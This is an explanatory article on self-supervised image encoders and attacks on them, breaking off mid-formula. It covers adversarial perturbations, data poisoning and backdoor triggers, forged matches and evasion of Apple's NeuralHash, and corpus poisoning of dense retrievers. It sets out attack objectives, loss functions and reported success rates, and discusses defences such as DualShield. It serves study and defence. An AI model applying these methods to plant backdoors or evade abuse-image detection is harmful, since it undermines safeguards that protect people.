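# Self-supervised representations and their vulnerability to adversarial and poisoning attacks

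## How self-supervised models place similar inputs close together, and where they can be attacked

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on data that nobody has labelled. In supervised learning, people attach an answer to every training example ("cat", "lorry", "malignant") and the network learns to reproduce those answers. In self-supervised learning, a computer derives the answers from the data, such as which crops came from the same photograph, which pixels were in a hidden patch, or which caption appeared beside an image on a web page.

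Researchers call such exercises pretext tasks because the answers are rarely useful in themselves. The goal is to train the encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers (its embedding) so that similar inputs get embeddings close together. The encoder's representation is the whole mapping from inputs to embeddings. Someone who wants to sort X-rays or search a photo library can start from a trained encoder and needs few labels of their own, sometimes none.

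Good encoders are expensive to train, so large companies tend to train and share them. In *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) compare a pre-trained encoder to an operating system and call a security flaw in it a single point of failure. A weakness that an attacker finds or plants in one encoder can affect every product that depends on it.

### SimCLR, step by step

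SimCLR is the clearest training method to start with. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for images.

SimCLR takes a batch of N photographs and makes two randomly altered copies of each, called views, by cropping at random and resizing, distorting the colours and blurring. The two views of one photograph form a positive pair. Each of the 2N views therefore has one positive partner, and the remaining 2(N−1) views are its negatives. SimCLR does not check what the negatives show, so views of two different photographs of dogs also form a negative pair.

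The encoder, by default a standard convolutional network with 50 layers (ResNet-50), turns each view into a vector *h* of 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z* of 128 numbers, and the training objective is computed only from *z*. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder. They found that training with the head improves the quality of *h*.

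To compare two vectors, SimCLR uses cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The contrastive loss for a positive pair of views *i* and *j* is then

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, the positive partner included. The fraction is the probability that a classifier would give to the right partner if it had to pick one from the line-up. The number τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

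For example, a batch of two photographs gives four views, so each view has one positive partner and two negatives. Suppose the positive similarity is 0.9, both negative similarities are 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5. The positive term is exp(1.8), about 6.05, and each negative term is exp(0.2), about 1.22. The fraction is 6.05 / (6.05 + 2.44) = 0.71, and the loss is −log 0.71, or about 0.34. If the positive similarity falls to 0.2, the positive term shrinks to 1.49, the fraction falls to 0.38, and the loss rises to about 0.97. This is close to the loss from pure guessing, where all three similarities are equal and the loss is log 3, about 1.10.

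A lower temperature makes the same differences in similarity affect the loss more. At 0.1, the first case has a loss of about 0.0007 and the second about 0.55. Training averages the loss over all positive pairs in both directions, computes how each weight in the two networks affects that average, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it, then repeats the process with the next batch. Real batches contain far more than two photographs. In the largest that Chen and colleagues tried, with 8,192 photographs, each positive pair is compared with 16,382 negatives.

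The choice of alterations determines what the encoder is trained to ignore, and anything that survives them in both views can serve as a cue for matching, whether or not it is useful. With cropping alone, most crops of one photograph have a similar mix of colours, and Chen and colleagues show that a colour histogram is enough to tell photographs apart. A network could then match the views while learning almost nothing about what is in them. Colour distortion makes that cue unreliable. Raising the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full increased the accuracy of a classifier on SimCLR's embeddings from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%.

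### Alignment and uniformity

What does a low contrastive loss amount to, geometrically? Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave the standard answer. Scale every embedding to length 1, and all of them lie on the surface of a sphere, though one with many more dimensions than a football. Alignment means that the two members of a positive pair land near each other. Uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the surface. Wang and Isola measure the two as losses, so lower is better in both cases:

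$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positive pairs}}\, \|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{2}}$$

Here *f* is the encoder with its output scaled to length 1, and α and *t* are positive constants that the user picks. The first formula is an average distance between partners. The second averages a quantity that is large for embeddings close together and nearly zero for those far apart, so crowding raises the measure. On the unit sphere the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 from the worked example become squared distances of 0.2 and 1.8. With *t* = 2, a random pair at squared distance 0.2 contributes a value of 0.67 to the average, while a pair at 1.8 contributes only 0.03.

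Alignment and uniformity are of little use on their own. An encoder can achieve perfect alignment by giving every image the same embedding, or perfect uniformity by scattering views at random over the sphere, but it is useless in both cases.

Wang and Isola prove that the contrastive loss favours both alignment and uniformity. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss, minus the logarithm of that number, splits into two terms. An encoder minimises the first term if and only if it is perfectly aligned. If perfectly uniform encoders exist, they minimise the second. The gap to this limit shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of negatives. No encoder can achieve both ideals on a finite set of photographs, because perfect alignment puts all views of one photograph on one point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. But measures of alignment and uniformity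 tracked performance on real tasks, and training directly on them, without the contrastive loss, did as well or better.

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that uniformity makes encoders easier to fool. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) contradict this claim in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*.

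### Other ways to train an encoder

SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so using more negatives requires a bigger batch and more hardware. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced a method, MoCo, that avoids this. MoCo keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches to use as negatives, adding the newest batch and dropping the oldest at each step. But the encoder also changes at every step, so older embeddings in the queue in effect come from a different network, and comparisons with them are less meaningful.

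MoCo addresses this with a second encoder that changes slowly, called the momentum encoder, which produces the embeddings in the queue. Training updates this encoder only indirectly, by setting its weights after each step to 0.999 times their old value plus 0.001 times the main encoder's weights. Replacing 0.999 with 0.9, which makes the encoder change faster, gave much worse results, and copying the main encoder's weights outright also worked poorly.

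Other methods don't use negatives. If training only pulls partners together, the easiest way to minimize the loss is to give every image the same embedding, which researchers call collapse. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, nevertheless got good embeddings without negatives. Their method, BYOL, uses two networks, called online and target. The online network receives one view and, through an extra component called the predictor, is trained to predict the target network's output for the other view. The loss is the squared distance between the two outputs after each is scaled to length 1. Training adjusts only the online network, and the target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights, much like MoCo's second encoder.

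BYOL grew out of an experiment with a randomly initialised, untrained network. A linear classifier using that network's embeddings got 1.4% of ImageNet right (ImageNet is the standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes). With embeddings from a second network that had learned to predict the first one's output, accuracy rose to 18.8%. BYOL in effect repeats this step many times. It is less clear why BYOL does not collapse into giving every input the same embedding. That solution still exists, but Grill and colleagues report that training never ended up there. They hypothesise that the combination of predictor and slow-moving target prevents it.

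*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which belongs to the same family. It has a student network and a teacher network, and the teacher's weights are again a moving average of the student's. Each network turns its output into a probability distribution over a fixed number of slots, and training makes the student's distribution match the teacher's. The teacher receives two large crops of a photograph, while the student receives these and several small ones, so the student learns to predict from a small part of the scene what the teacher produces for most of it.

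Collapse could happen here in two ways, with one slot taking all the probability or every slot getting the same share. DINO balances two operations on the teacher's output to prevent this. Centering subtracts a running average, which prevents the first kind of collapse but encourages the second. Sharpening lowers the temperature, which does the reverse. Caron and colleagues applied DINO mainly to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and let each patch draw on information from the others. The trained networks contained maps that trace the outlines of objects, although they had never been given outlines in training. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, cites an overlap between such maps and the true outlines of 45.9% for a DINO network and 27.3% for a supervised one.

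Çağatan and colleagues sort self-supervised methods by how they avoid collapse. SimCLR and MoCo use negatives, BYOL and DINO use an asymmetry between two networks, SwAV uses clusters, and Barlow Twins and VICReg require the separate numbers in an embedding to carry different information.

Masked autoencoders learn by reconstructing missing parts of an image instead of comparing views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut a photograph into 196 patches, hide three quarters of them at random, and run the encoder on the remaining 49. A second, smaller network, the decoder, receives the resulting embeddings plus a placeholder for each gap and fills in the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches. After training, they discard the decoder, as SimCLR does with its projection head. Language models of a similar design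 typically hide only about 15% of the words, but neighbouring patches of a photograph are so alike that a network could fill a few gaps by copying adjacent patches. No term in the loss pulls the embeddings of different images together, so any closeness between similar images is a by-product.

The last method, CLIP, needs images with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced it using 400 million images and their accompanying text, gathered from the internet. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. An image and its own caption form a positive pair, and the image and any other caption in the batch form a negative pair. After training, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings, so pictures and sentences can be compared directly.

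Researchers disagree about whether training on image-caption pairs is self-supervised. Jia and colleagues count it as self-supervised and treat the pairs as unlabelled data, because nobody wrote the captions as answers for a classifier. Others prefer "weakly supervised", because a person did write each caption, and a caption often says what is in the picture, so it works as a loose and unreliable label. The CLIP paper uses the term "natural language supervision". The dispute is mostly about words, but it matters for security because an attacker can falsify captions.

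### What people do with a finished encoder

Researchers usually test an encoder with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for labelled images, and train a classifier on them that can only draw flat boundaries between classes. When Caron and colleagues compared networks of the same size (ResNet-50), SimCLR reached 69.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, BYOL 74.4% and DINO 75.3%, against 79.3% for a network trained on ImageNet's labels.

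Unlike linear probing, fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights during training on the new task. With a large vision transformer, the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues scored 73.5% under a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 82.5% for the same network trained with labels from scratch. Evidently the embeddings contained the information, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use. The choice also matters for security, because a linear probe leaves any flaws in the encoder unchanged, while fine-tuning may or may not change them.

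Nearest-neighbour search needs no training. The user stores the embeddings of known images and finds the ones closest to that of a new image. Caron and colleagues labelled each image by a vote among its 20 nearest neighbours. DINO with a small vision transformer got 74.5% right, close to its 77.0% with a linear probe, while SimCLR got 60.7%, down from 69.1% with a linear probe. Without the vote, the same lookup can be used to search for images or detect near-duplicates.

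CLIP adds zero-shot classification, which also needs no labelled images. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and computes its embedding with the text encoder. CLIP then assigns a new image to the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. Jia and colleagues explain that a full sentence works better than the word "dog" alone because the training captions were mostly sentences.

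CLIP and the DINO line are probably the most widely used of these encoders in 2026, though no common count covers downloads and private use inside companies. Jia and colleagues chose CLIP and DINO as examples of foundation models in 2021, and the survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) lists DINOv2 as DINO's direct successor. These sources are evidence of the encoders' standing in research, and only indirect evidence of their market share.

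### Who can attack what

The possible attacks depend on whether the attacker can change the input to a finished system, the data used to train an encoder, or the encoder's weights before other people download them.

Controlling only the test input gives an attacker the least power, but it is the easiest kind of access to get, because anyone who can upload a picture has it. The attacker makes an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that a person would not notice or care, but enough to make the model err. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change allowed. One common rule limits the change to each pixel separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than eight steps. Other rules limit the total size of the change over the whole image. Budgets under different rules can't be compared directly, which often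 causes confusion.

The measure here is accuracy under attack, often reported as a relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy on untouched images. Gupta and colleagues use the relative drop because their models differ in accuracy before the attack. However, the relative drop can be misleading. If one encoder falls from 90% to 45% and another from 60% to 36%, the second has the smaller relative drop (40% against 50%), but the first still classifies more images correctly under attack.

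An attacker who can add or alter training data can poison the encoder. This is a realistic threat because datasets such as CLIP's come from the open internet, and Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that no human reviews the data before training. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model classify one particular input, such as one photograph of a person, as a class of the attacker's choosing, without affecting other inputs. Each model gives only one success or failure for such an input, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the share that misclassified the chosen image as intended.

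A backdoor is more general because it affects any image containing a pattern the attacker chooses, called the trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner. The attacker manipulates training so that the model assigns these images to the attacker's class. Jia and colleagues class this as an attack on both training and inference, since someone must later add the trigger to the input. According to *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), self-supervised training links the trigger to the class by pulling together the representations of two views of the same image.

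The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the result the attacker intended. For a backdoor, this is the share of images with the trigger that are classified as the chosen class. It should be read alongside clean accuracy and the success rate for an encoder with no backdoor. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with, and it matters because a backdoor that ruins the encoder is easy to notice. (Sun and colleagues list it as "backdoor accuracy", which is easy to mistake for the opposite.) On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Sun and colleagues measured a success rate of about 10% with no attack, presumably because one test image in ten belonged to the target class anyway. With 100 classes, the figure was about 1%. A success rate of 20% is therefore weak with ten classes but noticeable with 100.

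Availability poisoning aims to make an encoder perform badly in general, without targeting a class or using a trigger. Its success is measured by how far clean accuracy falls on downstream tasks, the tasks people later use the encoder for. The attacker may want to sabotage the encoder, or may just want to make their own pictures useless to whoever collects them.

An attacker who can change the published weights needs no access to the training data. The attacker can take a clean encoder, train it a little further to add a backdoor, and offer the result for download. This is harder than poisoning the data in one respect, because victims have to accept the file, but much easier in another, because the attacker controls the whole procedure and doesn't depend on someone else's training run picking up the poison. These backdoors are defined and measured in the same way as those introduced through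 data.

### How an attacker searches for a harmful change

Random noise within the budget rarely does much damage, so attackers search for changes that do. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the training loss, then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the directions after each, and brings the image back within the budget if a step exceeds it. This takes more computing time but finds more damaging changes, because a direction that increases the loss at the start may no longer do so after several steps. AutoAttack combines a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one aiming for any wrong answer and the other for particular wrong classes. The third looks for the nearest decision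 boundary, and the fourth, the Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs and no gradients. All of these attacks compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once, over many images, and can then add to any image. It is harder to find but takes much less computation to use.

Measured accuracy under attack depends on how well the attack searches for harmful changes to the input. A model that withstands FGSM may still fail against PGD, and a failed search does not prove that no harmful change exists. An attacker can also search without labels, either by raising the contrastive loss instead of a classifier's loss or by pushing the altered image's embedding as far as possible from the original embedding. Neither method requires knowledge of the downstream task.

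### The missing label

Poisoning a supervised model is simple in principle. In the classic backdoor attack, which Jia and colleagues describe, the attacker stamps a trigger on some training images and changes their labels to the target class, so the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. An attacker can poison a single image in the same way, by giving it the wrong label for the network to learn.

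An attacker who poisons a set of unlabelled photographs has no labels to falsify. According to Carlini and Terzis, the attacker can only try to influence where an image's embedding ends up and hope that a classifier they do not control then misclassifies it. The attack has to be in the images themselves, where the random crops and colour changes used in training may damage it. Sun and colleagues therefore consider attacks on this kind of training generally more difficult than attacks on supervised learning. Attacks on CLIP fall between the two in difficulty because CLIP trains on captioned images, and a false caption can partly substitute for a false label.

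The absence of labels also makes poisoning harder for a defender to detect. In supervised learning, a careful reviewer can find a false label by comparing it with the image. But a developer who trains a linear probe on a poisoned encoder may check every label in their own data, find them all correct, and still end up with a classifier whose output the trigger can control.

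## Attacks on systems that decide by closeness: Apple's NeuralHash and text search

Some systems decide things, such as whether to flag a photograph or return a document, directly from how close two embeddings are. An attacker who can move one embedding can therefore change the decision without having to guess how a later classifier would behave.

Apple's NeuralHash was a system of this kind. Apple announced it on 5 August 2021 as part of a plan to detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). Most large online services already scanned uploads for such images on their own servers, as Caudill's *On Apple, Privacy, and Device Control* (2021) pointed out. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) instead describes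 matching on the user's device, with Apple learning nothing about photographs that don't match.

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image, designed to stay the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. A cryptographic hash would not work for this, because changing one pixel changes the whole code. Older perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, use hand-designed image transforms, while NeuralHash uses a self-supervised encoder.

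### From photograph to 96 bits

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed public account of NeuralHash. It first resizes the photograph to 360 by 360 pixels. A small convolutional network with 1.8 million weights then turns the photograph into an embedding of 128 numbers. Apple trained this network with a contrastive loss, using photographs and their altered copies as positive pairs, but did not publish the training data or the exact loss.

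Apple states in its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) that it did not train NeuralHash on CSAM. This contradicts The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), which describes the training pairs as abuse images and modified versions of them.

The last step cuts the embedding down to 96 bits by a technique called locality-sensitive hashing. Imagine 96 flat planes through the centre of the embedding space. Each bit records which side of one plane the embedding is on:

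$$h_i(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ b_i \cdot z > 0, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here *z* is the embedding of image *x*, and *b*ᵢ is the direction perpendicular to plane *i*. A toy version might use two-number embeddings and three planes, whose perpendicular directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The embedding (0.8, 0.1) gives the products 0.8, 0.1 and −0.7, so its hash is 110. Moving the embedding slightly, to (0.8, −0.05), changes the products to 0.8, −0.05 and −0.85. This changes the hash to 100, although the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is 0.98.

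With 96 planes, an embedding is nearly always close to at least one. If the planes lay at random, two embeddings θ degrees apart would differ in 96 × θ/180 bits on average, so an angle of less than two degrees would be enough to flip one bit on average. Apple's cryptographic matching required identical hashes, so one flipped bit would prevent a match. This could happen even without an attack. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* quotes a warning that different Apple devices can compute hashes a few bits apart for the same photograph, because small rounding errors build up over the network's 200 or more layers.

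### Forged matches and evasion

An attacker can make NeuralHash fail in two ways. In a forged match, the attacker alters a harmless image until it has the same hash as an image on the list, perhaps to get an innocent person flagged. In evasion, the attacker alters a listed image until its hash changes and the system no longer finds it.

Evasion is easy when small changes to an image change its hash, so it is trivial against a cryptographic hash. An attacker can instead forge a match easily when similar images have similar hashes, by approaching the target hash gradually and checking at each step whether they are getting closer. Perceptual hashing depends on similar images having similar hashes. Forgery requires more knowledge than evasion, since the attacker must have at least one hash from the list as well as the algorithm.

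Apple had already shipped a version of NeuralHash in its operating systems, and later in August 2021 a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar reverse engineered it and published a tool for converting it to a standard format. Within hours, Cory Cornelius had used this work to construct two unrelated images with the same hash. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* then documented matches between existing, unmanipulated photographs with plain, solid-coloured backgrounds.

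Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac themselves and tested both attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For forged matches, they needed a stand-in for Apple's secret list, so they hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs. They gave each ImageNet photograph the closest dog hash as its target, then used gradients to reduce this loss:

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96} \max(0,\, -s_i\, y_i)$$

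where *y*ᵢ is the product *b*ᵢ · *z* from before, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the target's bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. A bit that is already right adds nothing to the loss. A wrong bit adds more the further the embedding is from the plane it must cross. A second term penalised visible changes to the photograph.

The attack succeeded on 90.81% of the photographs, after about 1,190 steps on average. The mean structural similarity to the original was 0.965, on a scale where identical images score 1. Most altered images had patches of colour, which were often hard to notice but sometimes conspicuous. The attack was probably easier because each photograph only had to match the nearest of some 20,000 hashes. An attacker who knew only one listed hash would face a harder search, but could choose a convenient photograph to start from.

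Evasion took much less effort than forging a match. With changes allowed anywhere in the image, Struppek and colleagues altered the hash of every photograph in about five steps on average. The altered photographs had a mean structural similarity of 0.9999 to the originals, and the overall change was about 29 times smaller than for a forged match. When they changed as few pixels as possible, they succeeded on 98.21% of photographs, changing an average of 21.5 pixels out of nearly 130,000.

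In these figures, an attack succeeds as soon as any bit of the hash flips. That is enough to evade a system that needs identical hashes, but it may not be enough if the list also contains near neighbours of each hash. Struppek and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with stricter targets. They succeeded every time, even when they had to flip more than half the bits, and structural similarity was still about 0.96.

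Ordinary editing also changed the hashes. Across ImageNet's training photographs, a horizontal flip changed 29% of the bits on average and a rotation of one degree changed more than 5%. Moderate compression changed about 2%, or roughly two bits out of 96. *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), an assessment published by Apple, says that resizing, cropping or compressing a picture "will not change its fingerprint". The measurements don't support that as a general rule. However, some of the tests were harsher than everyday editing, because Struppek and colleagues kept each image at its original size and filled missing areas with black.

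Their last experiment tested how much of a photograph's content remains in its hash. A classifier that received only the 96 bits picked the right ImageNet class 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. One hash therefore reveals little, but the hashes of a person's whole photo library might reveal more.

Bhatia and Meng (2022) found in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* that NeuralHash is approximately linear, so the combined effect of several changes is close to the sum of their separate effects. This helps attackers by making the result of an alteration easier to predict. Imperial College London's *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust* reports that an evasion attack also works on the winning model from Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, after converting its embeddings to 256 bits in the same way.

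### Apple's safeguards and the end of the plan

Apple's main defences against forgery were already public when the first collision appeared. On 10 August, Caudill criticised the company for giving no error rates and not mentioning adversarial research. Three days later, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), Apple released its threat model review, which addressed both points.

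The review sets a threshold of 30 matches, below which Apple could not decrypt any information about an account's matches. When Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with the list, it found three false matches. For its calculations it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. This calculation covers only accidental matches, and someone who can forge one match can forge 30 and send them all to the same person.

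Apple planned two more checks for that case. Its servers would use a second, independent perceptual hash to compare a reduced copy of each matching image with the list again. If the copies also matched, a human reviewer would look at them before anyone reported the user. Apple also encrypted the list so that users could not read the hashes, but anyone who had both a listed image and the algorithm could compute that image's hash.

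Educated Guesswork argues that, because of these safeguards, the collision changed little. The second hash only helps if an image forged against NeuralHash is unlikely to match under the second hash as well, and Apple published no figures on this. Human reviewers would probably prevent most false reports to the authorities, but they could struggle with a large number of forged images. Apple had no clear countermeasure against evasion except secrecy, which ended when NeuralHash was extracted. However, users could also avoid scanning by turning off iCloud Photos.

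This seems a fair reading of the risk to innocent users. A forged match had to pass several more steps, including a second hash and a reviewer, before it could lead to a false accusation. These checks did not protect against evasion, because an image that fails to match never reaches them.

Apple never carried out the plan. *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*, a blog post updated over two years, reports that Apple had postponed the plan by 4 September 2021 and cancelled it entirely by September 2023. Privacy groups had objected before anyone published a collision, so the attacks were at most part of the pressure on Apple.

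### Newer hashes, up to 2026

How much an attacker can do depends heavily on access to the model. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against black-box attackers, who cannot inspect the algorithm and must learn from its outputs. With realistic limits on the number of attempts and the visible damage to the image, all three were notably robust to evasion. This is consistent with the results of Struppek and colleagues, who had access to the network and its gradients. It suggests that running a hash only on a company's servers offers real protection, which Apple gave up by putting NeuralHash on users' devices.

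DinoHash is an attempt to make the hash more robust. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) started from self-supervised features of the DINO family and used adversarial fine-tuning to train the model to give an altered image the same hash that the original model, before fine-tuning, gives the unaltered image. Using the original model's hash as the target also guards against collapse. Singhi and colleagues report that attacks on the other hashes they tested succeeded almost every time, while DinoHash was more robust.

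In a stronger test in August 2026, Sun, Kim and colleagues (*Double Down on Defense*) attacked eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash and DinoHash, with full knowledge of each model. They evaded those two in 100% of cases at all three limits they set on the total change to the image. Singhi and colleagues instead limited the change to each pixel value, so the two studies' results can both be true. DinoHash may withstand small changes and still fail against larger ones.

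Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, DualShield, which does not change the hash model. It adds random noise to each new image and to the reference image, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes the majority result. An attacker must therefore change the image enough that most of the noisy comparisons fail. DualShield also has the owner alter an image slightly before publishing it, so that later copies match more reliably.

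The random noise also allows a mathematical guarantee. If at least a share *p* of noisy comparisons give a match, with *p* above one half, then no change to the new image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can turn the majority against it. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For *p* = 0.9 the guaranteed radius is 1.28σ, and for *p* = 0.6 it is only 0.25σ. In practice *p* comes from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

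| Hash | Evasion, original | Evasion, with DualShield | Ordinary edits that escape matching, original | Ordinary edits that escape matching, with DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| DinoHash | 100% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| SimDINO | 100% | 43.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| SSCD | 100% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 23.6% |

Averaged over all eight hashes, the evasion rate fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. This slightly overstates the improvement because one of the hashes, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, which makes it impossible to evade but useless. Without C-PDQ, the average is 13.5%. The guaranteed radius of about 0.3 is far below the attack budgets of 40, 90 and 180, so most of the measured resistance is not covered by the guarantee.

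The larger difficulty is that DualShield's second component, which hardens images, needs access to them before publication. This is possible for a photographer protecting new work, but not for abuse images that already circulate. For those, only the noisy comparison is available, and on its own it reduced average evasion to 43.8%. It also requires either the reference image or many hashes of noisy copies, whereas Apple's design used one hash per image. Hardening also visibly changes new images. For DinoHash, it lowered an image's structural similarity to the original to 0.70.

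### Passages that match many searches

Text search can have the same weakness. A dense retriever embeds the user's query with one encoder and the passages in a collection with another, then returns the passages whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the query's. If outsiders can add text to the collection, as they can on a forum or the open web, an attacker can plant a passage whose embedding is close to those of many queries.

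Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, introduced this attack under the name corpus poisoning. The poison goes into the collection that people search, and the encoders' training data and weights stay untouched. As *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) sets out, the attacker has a set of training queries *Q* and wants the planted passages to work on queries outside that set too. For a single passage *a*, the quantity to maximise is its average score:

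$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)\cdot E_p(a) = \bar{q}\cdot E_p(a)$$

where *E*_q and *E*_p are the two encoders and q̄ is the mean of the query embeddings. The attacker is therefore aiming at one point, the centre of the queries.

Suppose two queries have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best genuine passage for each scores 0.6. A planted passage with the embedding (0.7, 0.7), which points in the same direction as the queries' centre at (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.7 on both and ranks first for each, even if it answers neither. On a third query at (−1, 0), it scores −0.7, too low to be retrieved. This is why Zhong and colleagues group the queries into clusters when they make several passages, and design each passage to match one cluster.

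Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the attacker searches for replacements. HotFlip, the method named in the title of the 2025 reproduction, uses gradients to estimate which replacement for a word or word fragment would raise the score most. The attacker tries the promising replacements, keeps one that raises the score, and repeats the search. The passage doesn't have to resemble any original text, so the attacker can change it far more than an image under a small perturbation budget.

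Zhong and colleagues tested unsupervised retrievers such as Contriever, which learns from unlabelled text with a contrastive loss, and supervised ones such as DPR and ANCE, which learn from queries paired with relevant passages. The supervised retrievers seemed harder to attack, but the success rate still exceeded 50% with up to 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. The planted passages also worked well in collections they were not made for, including financial documents and online forums.

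The gap between the two groups suggests that training without labels leaves a retriever more exposed, but it is only weak evidence because these retrievers also differ in their training data and methods. The attack also assumes a lot of access, because the attacker needs a large set of realistic queries and gradients from the retriever, or from one similar enough for the passages to transfer.

An operator can look for signs of the optimisation. Passages built by substitution often read as gibberish, so the operator can use a language model to score how plausible each passage is as ordinary text and remove the lowest-scoring ones. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a later study of weaknesses in embedding-based search, cites work that uses such a score to detect attacks on language models. An attacker who expects this filter can also optimise for plausibility, but this leaves fewer useful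 substitutions. The operator can also check the length of the embeddings. Doubling a passage's embedding doubles its dot product with every query, so an unusually long embedding is suspicious. Scaling all embeddings to the same length removes this advantage, but it does not stop a passage whose embedding points towards the centre of a cluster.

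## Small image changes that disturb every task built on one encoder

NeuralHash and text search use embeddings directly. Most people who download an encoder train another model on top of it, such as a classifier for skin lesions or a model that estimates distances from a photograph. An attacker usually can't tell what that model is but can often guess the encoder, since many products start from the same few downloads. Knowing the encoder is enough to attack the embedding. If a small change to a photograph moves its embedding far from where it should be, any model trained on such embeddings will probably make a mistake.

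### Moving an embedding without knowing its use

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, use the plainest version of this attack. For an encoder *f*, an image *x* and a perturbation budget ε, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

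The condition on the right limits how much each pixel value can change. Kowalczuk and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and search for the change with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each changing every pixel value by up to 2/255.

This search cannot start from the untouched image. The reason is easiest to see with the squared distance, which has its maximum in the same place. Its gradient is

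$$\nabla_\delta \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2 = 2\,J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

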